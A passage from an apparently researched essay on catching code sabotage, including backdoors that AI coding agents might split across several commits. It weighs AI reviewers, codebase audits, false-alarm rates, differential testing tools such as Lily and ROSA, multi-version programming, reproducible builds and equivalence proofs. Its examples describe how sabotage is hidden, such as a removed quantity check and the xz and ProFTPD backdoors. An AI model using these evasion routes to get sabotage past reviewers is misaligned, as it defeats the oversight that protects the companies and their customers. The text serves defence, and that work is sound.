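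In both experiments, volunteers reviewed unfamiliar code once, so the results can't show whether the instruction still works after hundreds of pull requests. Reviewers would probably start to ignore a reminder attached to every change. A team might get more from a separate monthly session in which reviewers look for one specific harm, such as a customer receiving money they aren't owed.

Evidence on people reading a complete program is older and more limited. The closest study is a 2013 experiment, cited by Braz and colleagues, in which researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three kinds. No one found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

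### Larger diffs and risk scores

Combining commits produces larger diffs, and reviewers may read those less closely. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that the company runs on nearly all its pull requests. The reviewer reported problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 per change, and in 31% of changes of under 50 lines, averaging 0.5.

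Large changes get many more findings in total but fewer per line. Small changes averaged at least one finding per 100 lines, and large ones at most 0.75. The reviewer may overlook more in a long diff, or long diffs may contain more repetitive code with little to get wrong. Anthropic's figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but they give a team some reason to split a combined diff by subject before review, for instance by grouping all the changes that affect payments.

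A short diff can still be unsafe. In one of Anthropic's cases, a one-line change looked routine but would have stopped a live service from checking users' identities. The engineer who wrote it said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the mistake.

Meta gives each code change a risk score to decide which ones need human review. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), some changes by human programmers can merge without human review if they pass several automated checks, including review by an AI. On one route, only the 5% of changes with the lowest risk scores qualify by default. This seems a sensible way to save people's time, but scoring each change separately has the same limitation as reading each one separately. Most people would see "Remove redundant quantity check" as low-risk tidying. A team that adopts such a system could use some of the time it saves to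 read changes together.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer with access to the other files can read them without getting bored. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's tests of how much this access matters. Given only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Further training for code review improved the results again.

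Seeing more code led to fewer false alarms because a reviewer who sees only a diff has to guess about everything else. If the diff calls a charging function, the reviewer can either trust the function or complain that the caller might need a check, whereas a reviewer who can open the function can find out. Reading everything a change touches therefore adds less work than it seems to, since it avoids some of the work that wrong guesses create.

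AI reviewers sometimes find old flaws while reading the code around a new change. While reviewing a pull request for TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, Anthropic's reviewer noticed that nearby code was silently erasing stored encryption keys. The pull request hadn't caused this, and a person checking the diff would have had little reason to look there. A reviewer needs to make the same kind of discovery when a commit completes sabotage begun in earlier ones.

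*Sashiko*, the Linux Foundation's AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, can review a range of commits as well as a single one. Its documentation describes a series of stages. An early stage compares the code with the commit message and looks for side effects that the message omits. Other stages trace the program's execution or examine its memory use, and the last stages merge duplicate concerns and check the rest against the code. In a test based on 1,000 recent commits that fixed earlier bugs, Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs.

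Sashiko caught about half of the bugs in a test that contained only bugs human reviewers had missed, which is good evidence that an AI reviewer adds something. The documentation calls this in some sense better than human reviewers, but that comparison is unfair to the humans because Sashiko might have missed many of the bugs they caught before merging. Sashiko's developers put false alarms well within 20%, though they checked only a limited number by hand and found that most were debatable.

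AI reviewers have more trouble with evidence that builds up over several revisions. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) introduces MCR-Bench, which tests whether models can find defects and track them through successive rounds of review. The two existing review tools it tested consistently missed a large share of the defects. The models tested on their own included GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are no longer current, so newer ones may do better. The benchmark follows one pull request as its author revises it, with the whole discussion available. Reviewers have less information to connect commits that are merged weeks apart under unrelated titles.

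### Auditing the whole codebase

AI has made whole-codebase audits affordable for many more projects. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes one audit in which Anthropic used Claude to examine 25 open-source projects totaling more than five million lines of code. Claude listed over 17,000 settings, 3,842 of which affected security, and looked for combinations that weakened a protection.

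The oldest problem Claude found had gone unnoticed for more than two decades. One setting required users' programs to prove their identity with a certificate. Another was supposed only to delay that check, but when an administrator turned on both, the check never happened and the software gave no warning. Like the two commits in the kettle example, each setting was harmless without the other. Claude found the problem in the finished code, without needing to know when each setting was added. It also found 61 combinations of settings that weakened protections meant to apply before a user logs in, though nobody knows how many it missed.

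The audit pointed to the value of cutting off code that outsiders don't need to reach, which reduces the danger from every flaw in that code, deliberate or accidental, even if nobody has found it. In OpenSSH, the most widely used ssh software, outsiders could reach about 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature before the program checked whether the server allowed it. The developers changed this in version 10.6. Similarly, a routine clean-up of systemd nearly disabled the xz backdoor.

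AI audits have also become fairly accurate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers checked 97 findings, from 48 projects, that an early version of Anthropic's scanner had rated serious. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting. Another 11 were real but duplicated known problems or other findings, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on a widely used encryption library, called AI reports from about 18 months earlier "appalling" but said that Anthropic's were now as good as people's, and sometimes better.

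These audits reduce the advantage of splitting a backdoor across commits but don't eliminate it. In the earlier example, a backdoor gets past review 40% of the time in a single commit and 59% of the time in five pieces. If an independent audit then finds 80% of finished backdoors, those figures fall to 8% and 12%. Splitting still raises the saboteur's chance of success by the same proportion, but the difference shrinks from 19 percentage points to 4.

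Audits are less useful because they normally happen after the merge. With monthly audits, a backdoor completed on a random day would be live for about two weeks on average before the next audit, and a single night might be enough to copy a customer database. A company can run an extra audit before each release, but this helps more with software shipped to customers than with a website that changes many times a day.

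Some harmful code contains no technical flaw for an auditor to find. For example, the shop's software might send customers' order histories to a marketing firm. That could be a feature or a theft, depending on what the shop agreed to and what it told its customers, neither of which is in the code. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic's scanner can misunderstand a project's security assumptions, and that maintainers can tell it which inputs to treat as hostile. Such guidance is also important for the kettle refund, because an auditor who believes that only trusted staff upload spreadsheets might report the missing check as a minor weakness or leave it out.

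Research sabotage presents a similar problem. The three choices that put method B ahead of method A would all pass an audit for vulnerabilities, and an auditor looking for bias would first need to know what the experiment was for. An audit of the repository also doesn't cover files kept elsewhere, such as the build script in the xz release archive.

The model that audits the code may also make the same errors as the model that wrote it. Trębacz and colleagues studied OpenAI's coding agent and code reviewer when both used the same underlying model. The reviewer found known bugs less often in the agent's code than in code written by people, and its performance on the agent's code fell faster when it had less compute. Programmers changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by the agent, compared with 53% on pull requests written by people.

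These gaps don't prove that a model has the same blind spots when reviewing code as when writing it. The agent's code may differ in other ways, and the set of known bugs includes only those that somebody had already found. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that the reviewer was still similarly effective on both kinds of code. But if a model doesn't treat a certain check as necessary, monthly audits by the same model could miss its absence every time. A model from another developer is more likely to catch the omission, though both developers may train on much the same public code and produce models that make the same mistakes.

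### False alarms

Cross-commit review can produce many more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a company divides its history into 10,000 groups of related commits, one of which contains sabotage. An AI reviewer flags a sabotaged group 80% of the time and a harmless group 2% of the time. On average, it raises 0.8 real alarms and about 200 false ones, so about one alarm in 250 is real.

If a share π of groups of commits is sabotaged, the reviewer detects a share *d* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then the chance that an alarm is real is πd / (πd + (1 − π)f). When sabotage is rare, *f* matters much more than *d*. Raising detection from 80% to 100% improves that chance only from one in 251 to one in 201. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 1%, with detection still at 80%, improves it to one in 126.

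If each alarm takes two hours to investigate, the 201 alarms take about 400 hours, or ten weeks of one person's work. A company can reduce this work by running a second check on each alarm, or by ranking the groups first and examining only the riskiest. For the ranking, suppose 5% of groups affect code where sabotage could do serious damage, such as payment or monitoring code, and a saboteur would choose one of those groups 80% of the time. Suppose also a second check has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent of the first check's errors.

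| Procedure | Chance of catching the sabotage | Alarms to investigate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check on every group | 80% | 201 | 0.4% |
| Two checks on every group | 64% | 4.6 | 14% |
| One check on the riskiest 5% | 64% | 10.6 | 6% |
| Two checks on the riskiest 5% | 51% | 0.7 | 72% |

Either measure greatly reduces the work, but together they miss about half of the sabotage. The second check would also work less well in practice than the table suggests, because its errors would rarely be independent of the first check's. Legitimate code that looks strange to one reviewer will often look strange to another. If the second check cleared only half of the false alarms and still kept 80% of the real ones, one in 157 of the remaining alarms would be real, and the company would have 101 alarms to investigate instead of five. A second reading by the same model may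 achieve little more than that. Running the code to see whether the harm occurs would be a better second check, since it doesn't depend on another opinion.

Companies already filter AI findings this way when they look for ordinary flaws. Anthropic's reviewer has several agents search in parallel, verify what they find and rank it by severity, and engineers mark less than 1% of the results as incorrect. GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects in a pilot described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). The reports amount to at most about one in 20 of the raw findings, though some of the rest may have been real flaws that were duplicates or too minor to report.

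A reviewer can have an error rate below 1% even when only one in 250 of its alarms is real, because very few large codebases contain sabotage. Most contain plenty of accidental bugs, so a good reviewer that looks for flaws will usually be right. But the same reviewer could describe a missing check perfectly and still be wrong nearly every time it called one deliberate.

A team should ask the reviewer to find flaws and leave intent until later. An alarm about an honest mistake is still useful if it leads to a fix. The team can then look for intent in the few cases that justify the effort, such as several flaws that weaken the same protection. This works less well for research, where an honest but questionable choice may not need fixing, so more of the alarms won't lead to a fix.

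How many false alarms to accept depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do. Under a formula from Trębacz and colleagues, a comment is worth making when the expected benefit of a correct one exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm of a false alarm. OpenAI chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that a noisy reviewer offers no protection once programmers bypass it. That choice is probably right for ordinary pull requests.

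The same formula can justify using a reviewer that raises many more false alarms on critical code. If an investigation costs $200 and only one alarm in 251 is real, following up every alarm is worthwhile when the sabotage would cost more than about $50,000, as a backdoor in a payment system easily could. A company could therefore run a reviewer that raises few alarms on every pull request and a more sensitive one on its most important code once a month, with staff who expect most alarms to be false.

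Those staff would still find it hard to stay alert after 200 false alarms. With permission from somebody senior, the company could add test flaws to a copy of the code that never goes live. This would give staff something to find and let the company replace the assumed 80% and 2% with its own measurements.

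## Testing two versions against each other

In a review, a person or a model reads code and works out what it will do. A team can also run the code and check the results, but then it has to know which results are right. For a program that prices orders, someone would have to work out the correct price of every test order, which nobody can do by hand for a million orders.

Differential testing avoids most of this work by running two versions or implementations on the same inputs and examining any difference in their outputs. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer maker DIGITAL used it on C compilers. The testers gave the same generated program to several compilers. If one compiler's result differed from the others, they had found a likely bug without knowing the right answer in advance.

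Two correct C compilers can disagree because the rules of C leave some choices open, so a difference isn't always a bug. The comparison can also miss a flaw that both versions share. The inputs also have to reach the code that matters. McKeeman reports that random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, so the testers generated inputs at seven levels of quality, ending with valid programs that resembled real ones.

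A team worried about sabotage can compare the code before and after a series of commits, two programs written separately for the same task, or two builds of the same source code.

### Before and after a change

Google's engineers run the same input through two versions of their code, as Gulzar, Zhu and Han describe in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*. This works best for a commit that claims to change no behaviour, such as "Remove redundant quantity check". The old version's output is then the expected output for every input, and any difference in the new version's output contradicts the commit message.

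Even so, the result depends on where the test enters the program. If the test calls the shop's charging function directly with an order for minus three kettles, the old version rejects it and the new one pays out. If the test places orders only through the basket and the telephone screen, both versions give the same result, because the basket and the screen still reject the order. An engineer who saw the difference might also dismiss it because no caller can send a negative quantity, which would remain true for only six weeks.

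New features are harder to test this way. The old version of the shop has no spreadsheet page, so the two versions give different results for every uploaded spreadsheet, whether or not the order is honest, and a tester can't tell from the comparison which differences are wrong. The tester could instead enter the same order through the new version's telephone screen and its spreadsheet page. Both should treat the order the same way, and an order for minus three kettles would show that they don't.

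When harm depends on several commits, running the code has an advantage over reading the diff because the test runs the whole program, including old code that the diff leaves out. An input that triggers the harm will give different results just before and just after the commit that completes it, even if the diff looks harmless.

Comparing versions further apart can also reveal harm that builds up gradually, such as the slowing of the shop's pages. Normal variation in load times might hide the delay added by any one commit, but not the total delay after forty commits.

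Unfortunately, intended differences also accumulate. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, measured how much this affects Lily, their tool for finding backdoors by comparing two versions of a program. Lily generates inputs for ten minutes and records which kinds of system call each one causes. System calls are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. Lily raises an alarm only if an input makes the new version produce a combination of system calls that the old version doesn't produce for that input and that is unusual for the new version. A legitimate change that affects many ordinary inputs therefore usually doesn't trigger an alarm.

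The researchers ran Lily 20 times on each of 432 harmless commits and 50 harmless releases of open-source programs, and tested each half of the rule separately.

| What raises an alarm | False alarms, single commits | False alarms, whole releases |
|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour that is new | 10% | 58% |
| Any behaviour that is unusual | 14% | 20% |
| Only behaviour that is both | 0.2% | 4.3% |

The releases came from successive versions of Debian and Ubuntu, often about two years apart. Raising an alarm for every new behaviour would have interrupted more than half of the release tests, so the simple form of the comparison would be nearly useless over such a long period.

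With the full rule, Lily caught planted backdoors in 90% of runs on single commits and 83% of runs on releases. It also showed where to look. One real backdoor, in the file server vsFTPd, gave full control of the computer to anyone whose username contained a smiley. The infected release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines in five files, and Lily narrowed these down to seven lines in one file.

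At these rates, if one commit in 10,000 contained a backdoor, about one alarm in 23 would be real. Checking that many false alarms is manageable, and the ratio is much better than the one in 251 from the earlier AI reviewer example, though the error rates in that example were only assumed.

Kokkonis and colleagues say that Lily would probably have prevented three real attacks, including one in 2010 in which intruders replaced the official release of the file server ProFTPD. But Lily detected the ProFTPD backdoor in only 34 of 80 runs on releases, so a single run would probably have missed it. Five runs would detect it about 94% of the time if they were independent and equally likely to succeed. The researchers attribute the misses to old harnesses, the code that connects the input generator to the program, and Lily did better on ProFTPD with a newer one.

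The researchers also recreated a 2021 attack on the programming language PHP, in which intruders added a backdoor in one commit, removed it in a second and restored it in a third. Lily caught each addition in 80% of runs. Each addition put the whole backdoor in a single commit, though, so this wasn't cross-commit sabotage. The researchers planted all their other test backdoors whole too, so nobody has measured how well Lily detects a backdoor split across commits. The split shouldn't matter much in a release comparison, since Lily runs only the two finished versions.

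Lily needs an old version with no backdoor, because a backdoor in both versions would make them behave alike. The team also has to choose what to compare. System calls are a good choice for backdoors that run commands or open files. In the shop's case, system calls would show that it had contacted the card company, but not whether it had charged the customer or paid them, so the shop would also need to compare the amounts.

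### The chance of hitting a trigger

Two versions can differ on one secret input and agree on everything else. If a random input triggers the hidden behaviour with probability *q*, then *N* independent random tests will trigger it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

| Inputs that set it off | Random tests | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 million | 63% |
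| One in a million | 3 million | 95% |
| A single 64-bit value | 1 trillion | About 5 in 100 million |

A 64-bit value has about 18 billion billion possibilities, so even a trillion tests cover almost none of them.

If a million random tests show no difference, a tester can be 95% confident that the versions differ on no more than about three inputs in a million. Customers will rarely hit such an input by accident, but this result offers little assurance against a backdoor, because the attacker knows the trigger and can use it every time.

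The value of *q* also depends on how the tester generates inputs. A generator that picks quantities from 1 to 100 will never find the kettle refund, while one that includes negative numbers will find it almost immediately.

Fuzzers can do far better than random guessing by tracking which parts of the code each input reaches. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and tries small variations of it. Some fuzzers also split a comparison with a long secret value into one-byte comparisons. A 64-bit value has eight bytes, each with 256 possible values. If the fuzzer keeps each correct byte it finds, it needs about 8 × 256, or 2,048, guesses on average, provided that each guess changes the right byte. A real fuzzer needs many more because it doesn't know which part of the input to change, but it now has a realistic chance of finding the value.

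Members of the same research group had used this kind of fuzzing in an earlier tool, *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025), which doesn't need an old version of the program. ROSA fuzzes the program for a minute to collect ordinary inputs, then continues for hours. It matches each new input with the ordinary one that ran the most similar parts of the code, and checks whether both caused the same kinds of system call. For example, two wrong passwords should both lead to an error message, so a seemingly wrong password that starts a program instead will stand out.

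The researchers tested ROSA on 17 backdoors, seven real and ten planted for the experiment, with ten eight-hour runs on each. It found all 17, but it found the one in a Belkin router only after the researchers supplied starting inputs aimed at the part of the program that reads web addresses. Overall, 156 of 180 runs succeeded, in an hour and a half on average. A person then had to examine about seven suspicious inputs per program, at roughly two minutes each.

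The fuzzer didn't hit the trigger in any of the 24 failed runs. In every run where it did, ROSA recognised the backdoor. This suggests that finding the trigger is the main difficulty, at least for backdoors like these. The researchers left out xz because its backdoor responded only to someone with the attacker's private key. A nearly correct digital signature is rejected just as a random one is, so the fuzzer can't work towards a valid one step by step.

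ROSA is slower than Lily and raises more false alarms, but it can examine code that may already contain a backdoor. Kokkonis and colleagues therefore suggest auditing a project once with ROSA and using Lily for later changes. That combination seems sensible for a company that had been merging an agent's code for a year before it began to worry about backdoors.

### Two programs written separately

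Reviewers can test a new feature, which the old version lacks, by comparing it with a second implementation of the same feature. The best-known example is *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (Brubaker, Jana and colleagues, 2014), which compared eight libraries that check the certificates websites use to prove their identity. The researchers collected 243,246 real certificates, broke them into parts and recombined the parts into 8,127,600 "frankencerts", many with combinations that no honest website would use. If one library accepted a certificate and another rejected it, at least one of them was probably wrong.

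The comparison produced 208 distinct discrepancies, which the researchers traced to 15 causes. Some were serious. The MatrixSSL library let anybody with a valid certificate in an old format issue fake certificates for any website. The GnuTLS library was supposed to accept old-format authority certificates only if the computer already trusted them, but two flags in its code didn't match, so it accepted others too. None of the real certificates in the collection triggered the GnuTLS bug, so a comparison that used only everyday inputs would have missed it, but an attacker could have made a certificate that triggered it.

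Those eight libraries already existed. A company usually has just one version of its own code, and paying people to write another is expensive. Coding agents make a second version much cheaper, but it will be less useful if it contains the same mistakes as the first.

People who work separately tend to make the same mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

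The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused these errors.

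The experiment is strong evidence against trusting a majority vote among programs, which is the use Knight and Leveson had in mind. It is weaker evidence against differential testing, which only needs one program to disagree. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed together, so comparing all 27 would have revealed a disagreement on every input where any of them failed. About 80% of the individual failures happened when every other program was right, although one unusually bad program accounts for half of all the failures. The risk of missing a failure is greater with only two programs, because comparing them won't reveal an input on which both give the same wrong answer.

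### Errors that AI models share

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using the same specification but with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

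The excess is smaller than for the students, but this is weak evidence that agents are more independent. The expected number depends heavily on a few bad programs, and the Pascal programs alone had 155 times as many shared failures as expected. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and with several companies' models.

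Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs, using the majority's answer as the group's answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst program failed 10,469 times, while no group failed more than 419 times. Voting removed the effects of the one very bad program, but it couldn't correct the mistake about circles when two programs in a group had made it.

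Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found much the same on 224 programming problems with twelve models, which are no longer among the best. Combining five programs by majority vote raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. That is 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell to 24% when all five came from the same model. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest size allowed, where a tester most needs a second opinion. Changing the prompt made hardly any difference, so asking the same model again in different words is a poor way to get an independent version.

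It isn't clear whether this will improve as models do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Their result is more relevant here because it concerns code, but they tested only twelve models, while Kim and colleagues tested more than 350.

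All these studies measured honest mistakes. A backdoor is less likely to appear in both versions, because a second author has no reason to invent the same secret password. If one agent plants a backdoor and another writes an honest version of the same program, their outputs will differ whenever a test triggers the backdoor. Comparison should therefore work better against one agent's sabotage than against a common misunderstanding. This advantage disappears if both versions come from copies of a model whose training was poisoned, since both copies might have learned to plant the same backdoor. A company that wants a second version should get it from another developer's model, or from people.

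The shop could also keep both versions running after the tests. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 system in which two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings, and disconnected if their results differed by too much. Sweden's railways used two programs for signalling in the Gothenburg area and turned the lights red if the programs' results differed. The shop could have two separately written functions price each order, and hold any order for which the two prices differ.

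Comparing the two versions in live use largely solves the problem of rare triggers. An attacker has to supply the trigger to use the backdoor, and the two versions' outputs then differ, no matter how many earlier tests missed it. But the company has to maintain both versions, and the code that compares them must itself be free of sabotage. Most companies would probably find this worthwhile only for small, critical pieces of code, such as code that handles payments or monitors agents.

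### Two builds of one source

People review source code, but computers run the binary, the program that a compiler makes from it, and sabotage can enter during compilation. The classic demonstration is *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. It described a compiler that recognised when it was compiling Unix's login program and added a backdoor that didn't appear in the login program's source.

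A reader could still have found the trick in the compiler's source code. But a C compiler is usually written in C and compiles itself, so Thompson added a second trick that detected the compiler's own source and inserted both tricks into the new compiler. He could then remove both tricks from the source code, and every new compiler built with the compromised one would still contain the backdoor.

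David A. Wheeler developed a way to detect this, called diverse double-compiling. It uses a second, unrelated compiler and takes three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with what the suspect compiler produces from its own source.

The compiler built in the first step won't match the suspect one, because two compilers translate the same source into different instructions. But it should behave as its source specifies, so when it compiles that source in the second step, the result should be identical to an untampered version of the suspect compiler. If the suspect compiler matches this result, it corresponds to its source, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same hidden change. Any mismatch needs an explanation. The method assumes that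 compiling the same source twice gives identical results, and it can't show that the source itself is harmless.

Reproducible builds apply a simpler form of this comparison to ordinary software. Developers remove anything that makes one build differ from the next, such as the date, so that people who compile the same source independently get identical files. If the file on a project's website doesn't match the others, somebody may have tampered with it. Nobody has to understand the code to make this check, as with the comparison that exposed the altered Linux mirror in 2003.

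Kokkonis and colleagues point out that reproducible builds can reveal tampering while software is being built or distributed, but not backdoors that enter through commits or dependencies. With xz, two independent builders' results would have depended on where each got the source.

| Source used by the two builders | Result |
|---|---|
| Both use the release archive | Identical libraries, both with the backdoor |
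| One uses the archive, the other the Git repository | Different libraries |
| Both use the Git repository | Identical libraries, neither with a working backdoor |

In the first case, a successful reproducible build would have been falsely reassuring. The second comparison would have been useful because only the archive contained the script that extracted the hidden code, but someone would still have had to investigate the difference.

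Reproducible builds don't protect against an agent that makes the harmful change through ordinary commits, because both builders would compile the kettle refund from the same source and get the same faulty shop software. Reproducible builds do stop an agent with access to the build system from adding code to the product that no reviewer could have read, so a company can be sure that its reviewers are reading the code the product is built from.

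### Proofs that two versions behave alike

A mathematical proof can cover every input, not just the ones tested. To compare two versions of the charging function, a program called a solver can treat the quantity as an unknown, *n*, and search for a value that makes the versions behave differently. For the commit that removed the check, it would return a number below one. If it could prove that no value of *n* makes the versions differ, they would be equivalent. The solver can find even values that random tests would rarely hit, because it works from the conditions in the code instead of guessing inputs.

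*Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) explains that program equivalence is undecidable, meaning no method can settle it for every pair of programs, so practical tools have to accept incomplete or sometimes mistaken answers. One compromise is to prove equivalence only for inputs up to a certain size. Brubaker and colleagues mention a tool of this kind, UC-KLEE, which found bugs in several programs, including itself.

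Size is the other obstacle. Brubaker and colleagues decided against a related method for certificates because it has to analyse every step the program takes. Their simplest test ran about 28 million instructions, more than 100 times as many as for a web request the method had handled before.

AI reduces the cost of proofs that are too hard for a solver alone, because a model can write them instead of a specialist. A small, fixed program can check every step and will reject a false proof whoever wrote it, so the company doesn't have to trust the model. This makes writing proofs one of the safest kinds of work to give to an agent that might be a saboteur.

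The effort needed to prove code correct has probably fallen most for small functions with a precise purpose. It is harder to say how much it has fallen for ordinary business software, where writing the proof is only part of the work. The shop's code depends on a database, a card company and customers' browsers, and somebody would have to describe these precisely before an agent could prove anything about them.

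Commits that claim to change no behaviour avoid much of this difficulty, because the only thing to prove is that the new version does the same as the old one. A company could require its agents to supply that proof with every such commit. The agent that removed the quantity check could have proved only that the two versions behave alike for every quantity of at least one. Its proof would have recorded the condition that the shop's safety now depended on. Six weeks later, an automatic check could have rejected the spreadsheet page until its author showed that the page met that condition.

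A proof covers only what its statement mentions. Most statements cover a program's results but not its running time, which attackers can sometimes use to work out a secret. Running time can also help defenders, as it did when slow logins led Freund to the xz backdoor. A proof about source code usually depends on the compiler, the outside libraries and the server settings working correctly. A proof that the new version matches the old one doesn't rule out a backdoor that was already in the old one.

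For a new feature, somebody has to write a specification of what the code should do, and that specification can be wrong. Suppose the one for the spreadsheet page says that the shop must charge each customer the price multiplied by the quantity. An order for minus three kettles at $20 each then produces a charge of minus $60, which means the shop pays the customer $60, and an agent could prove that the page meets the specification.
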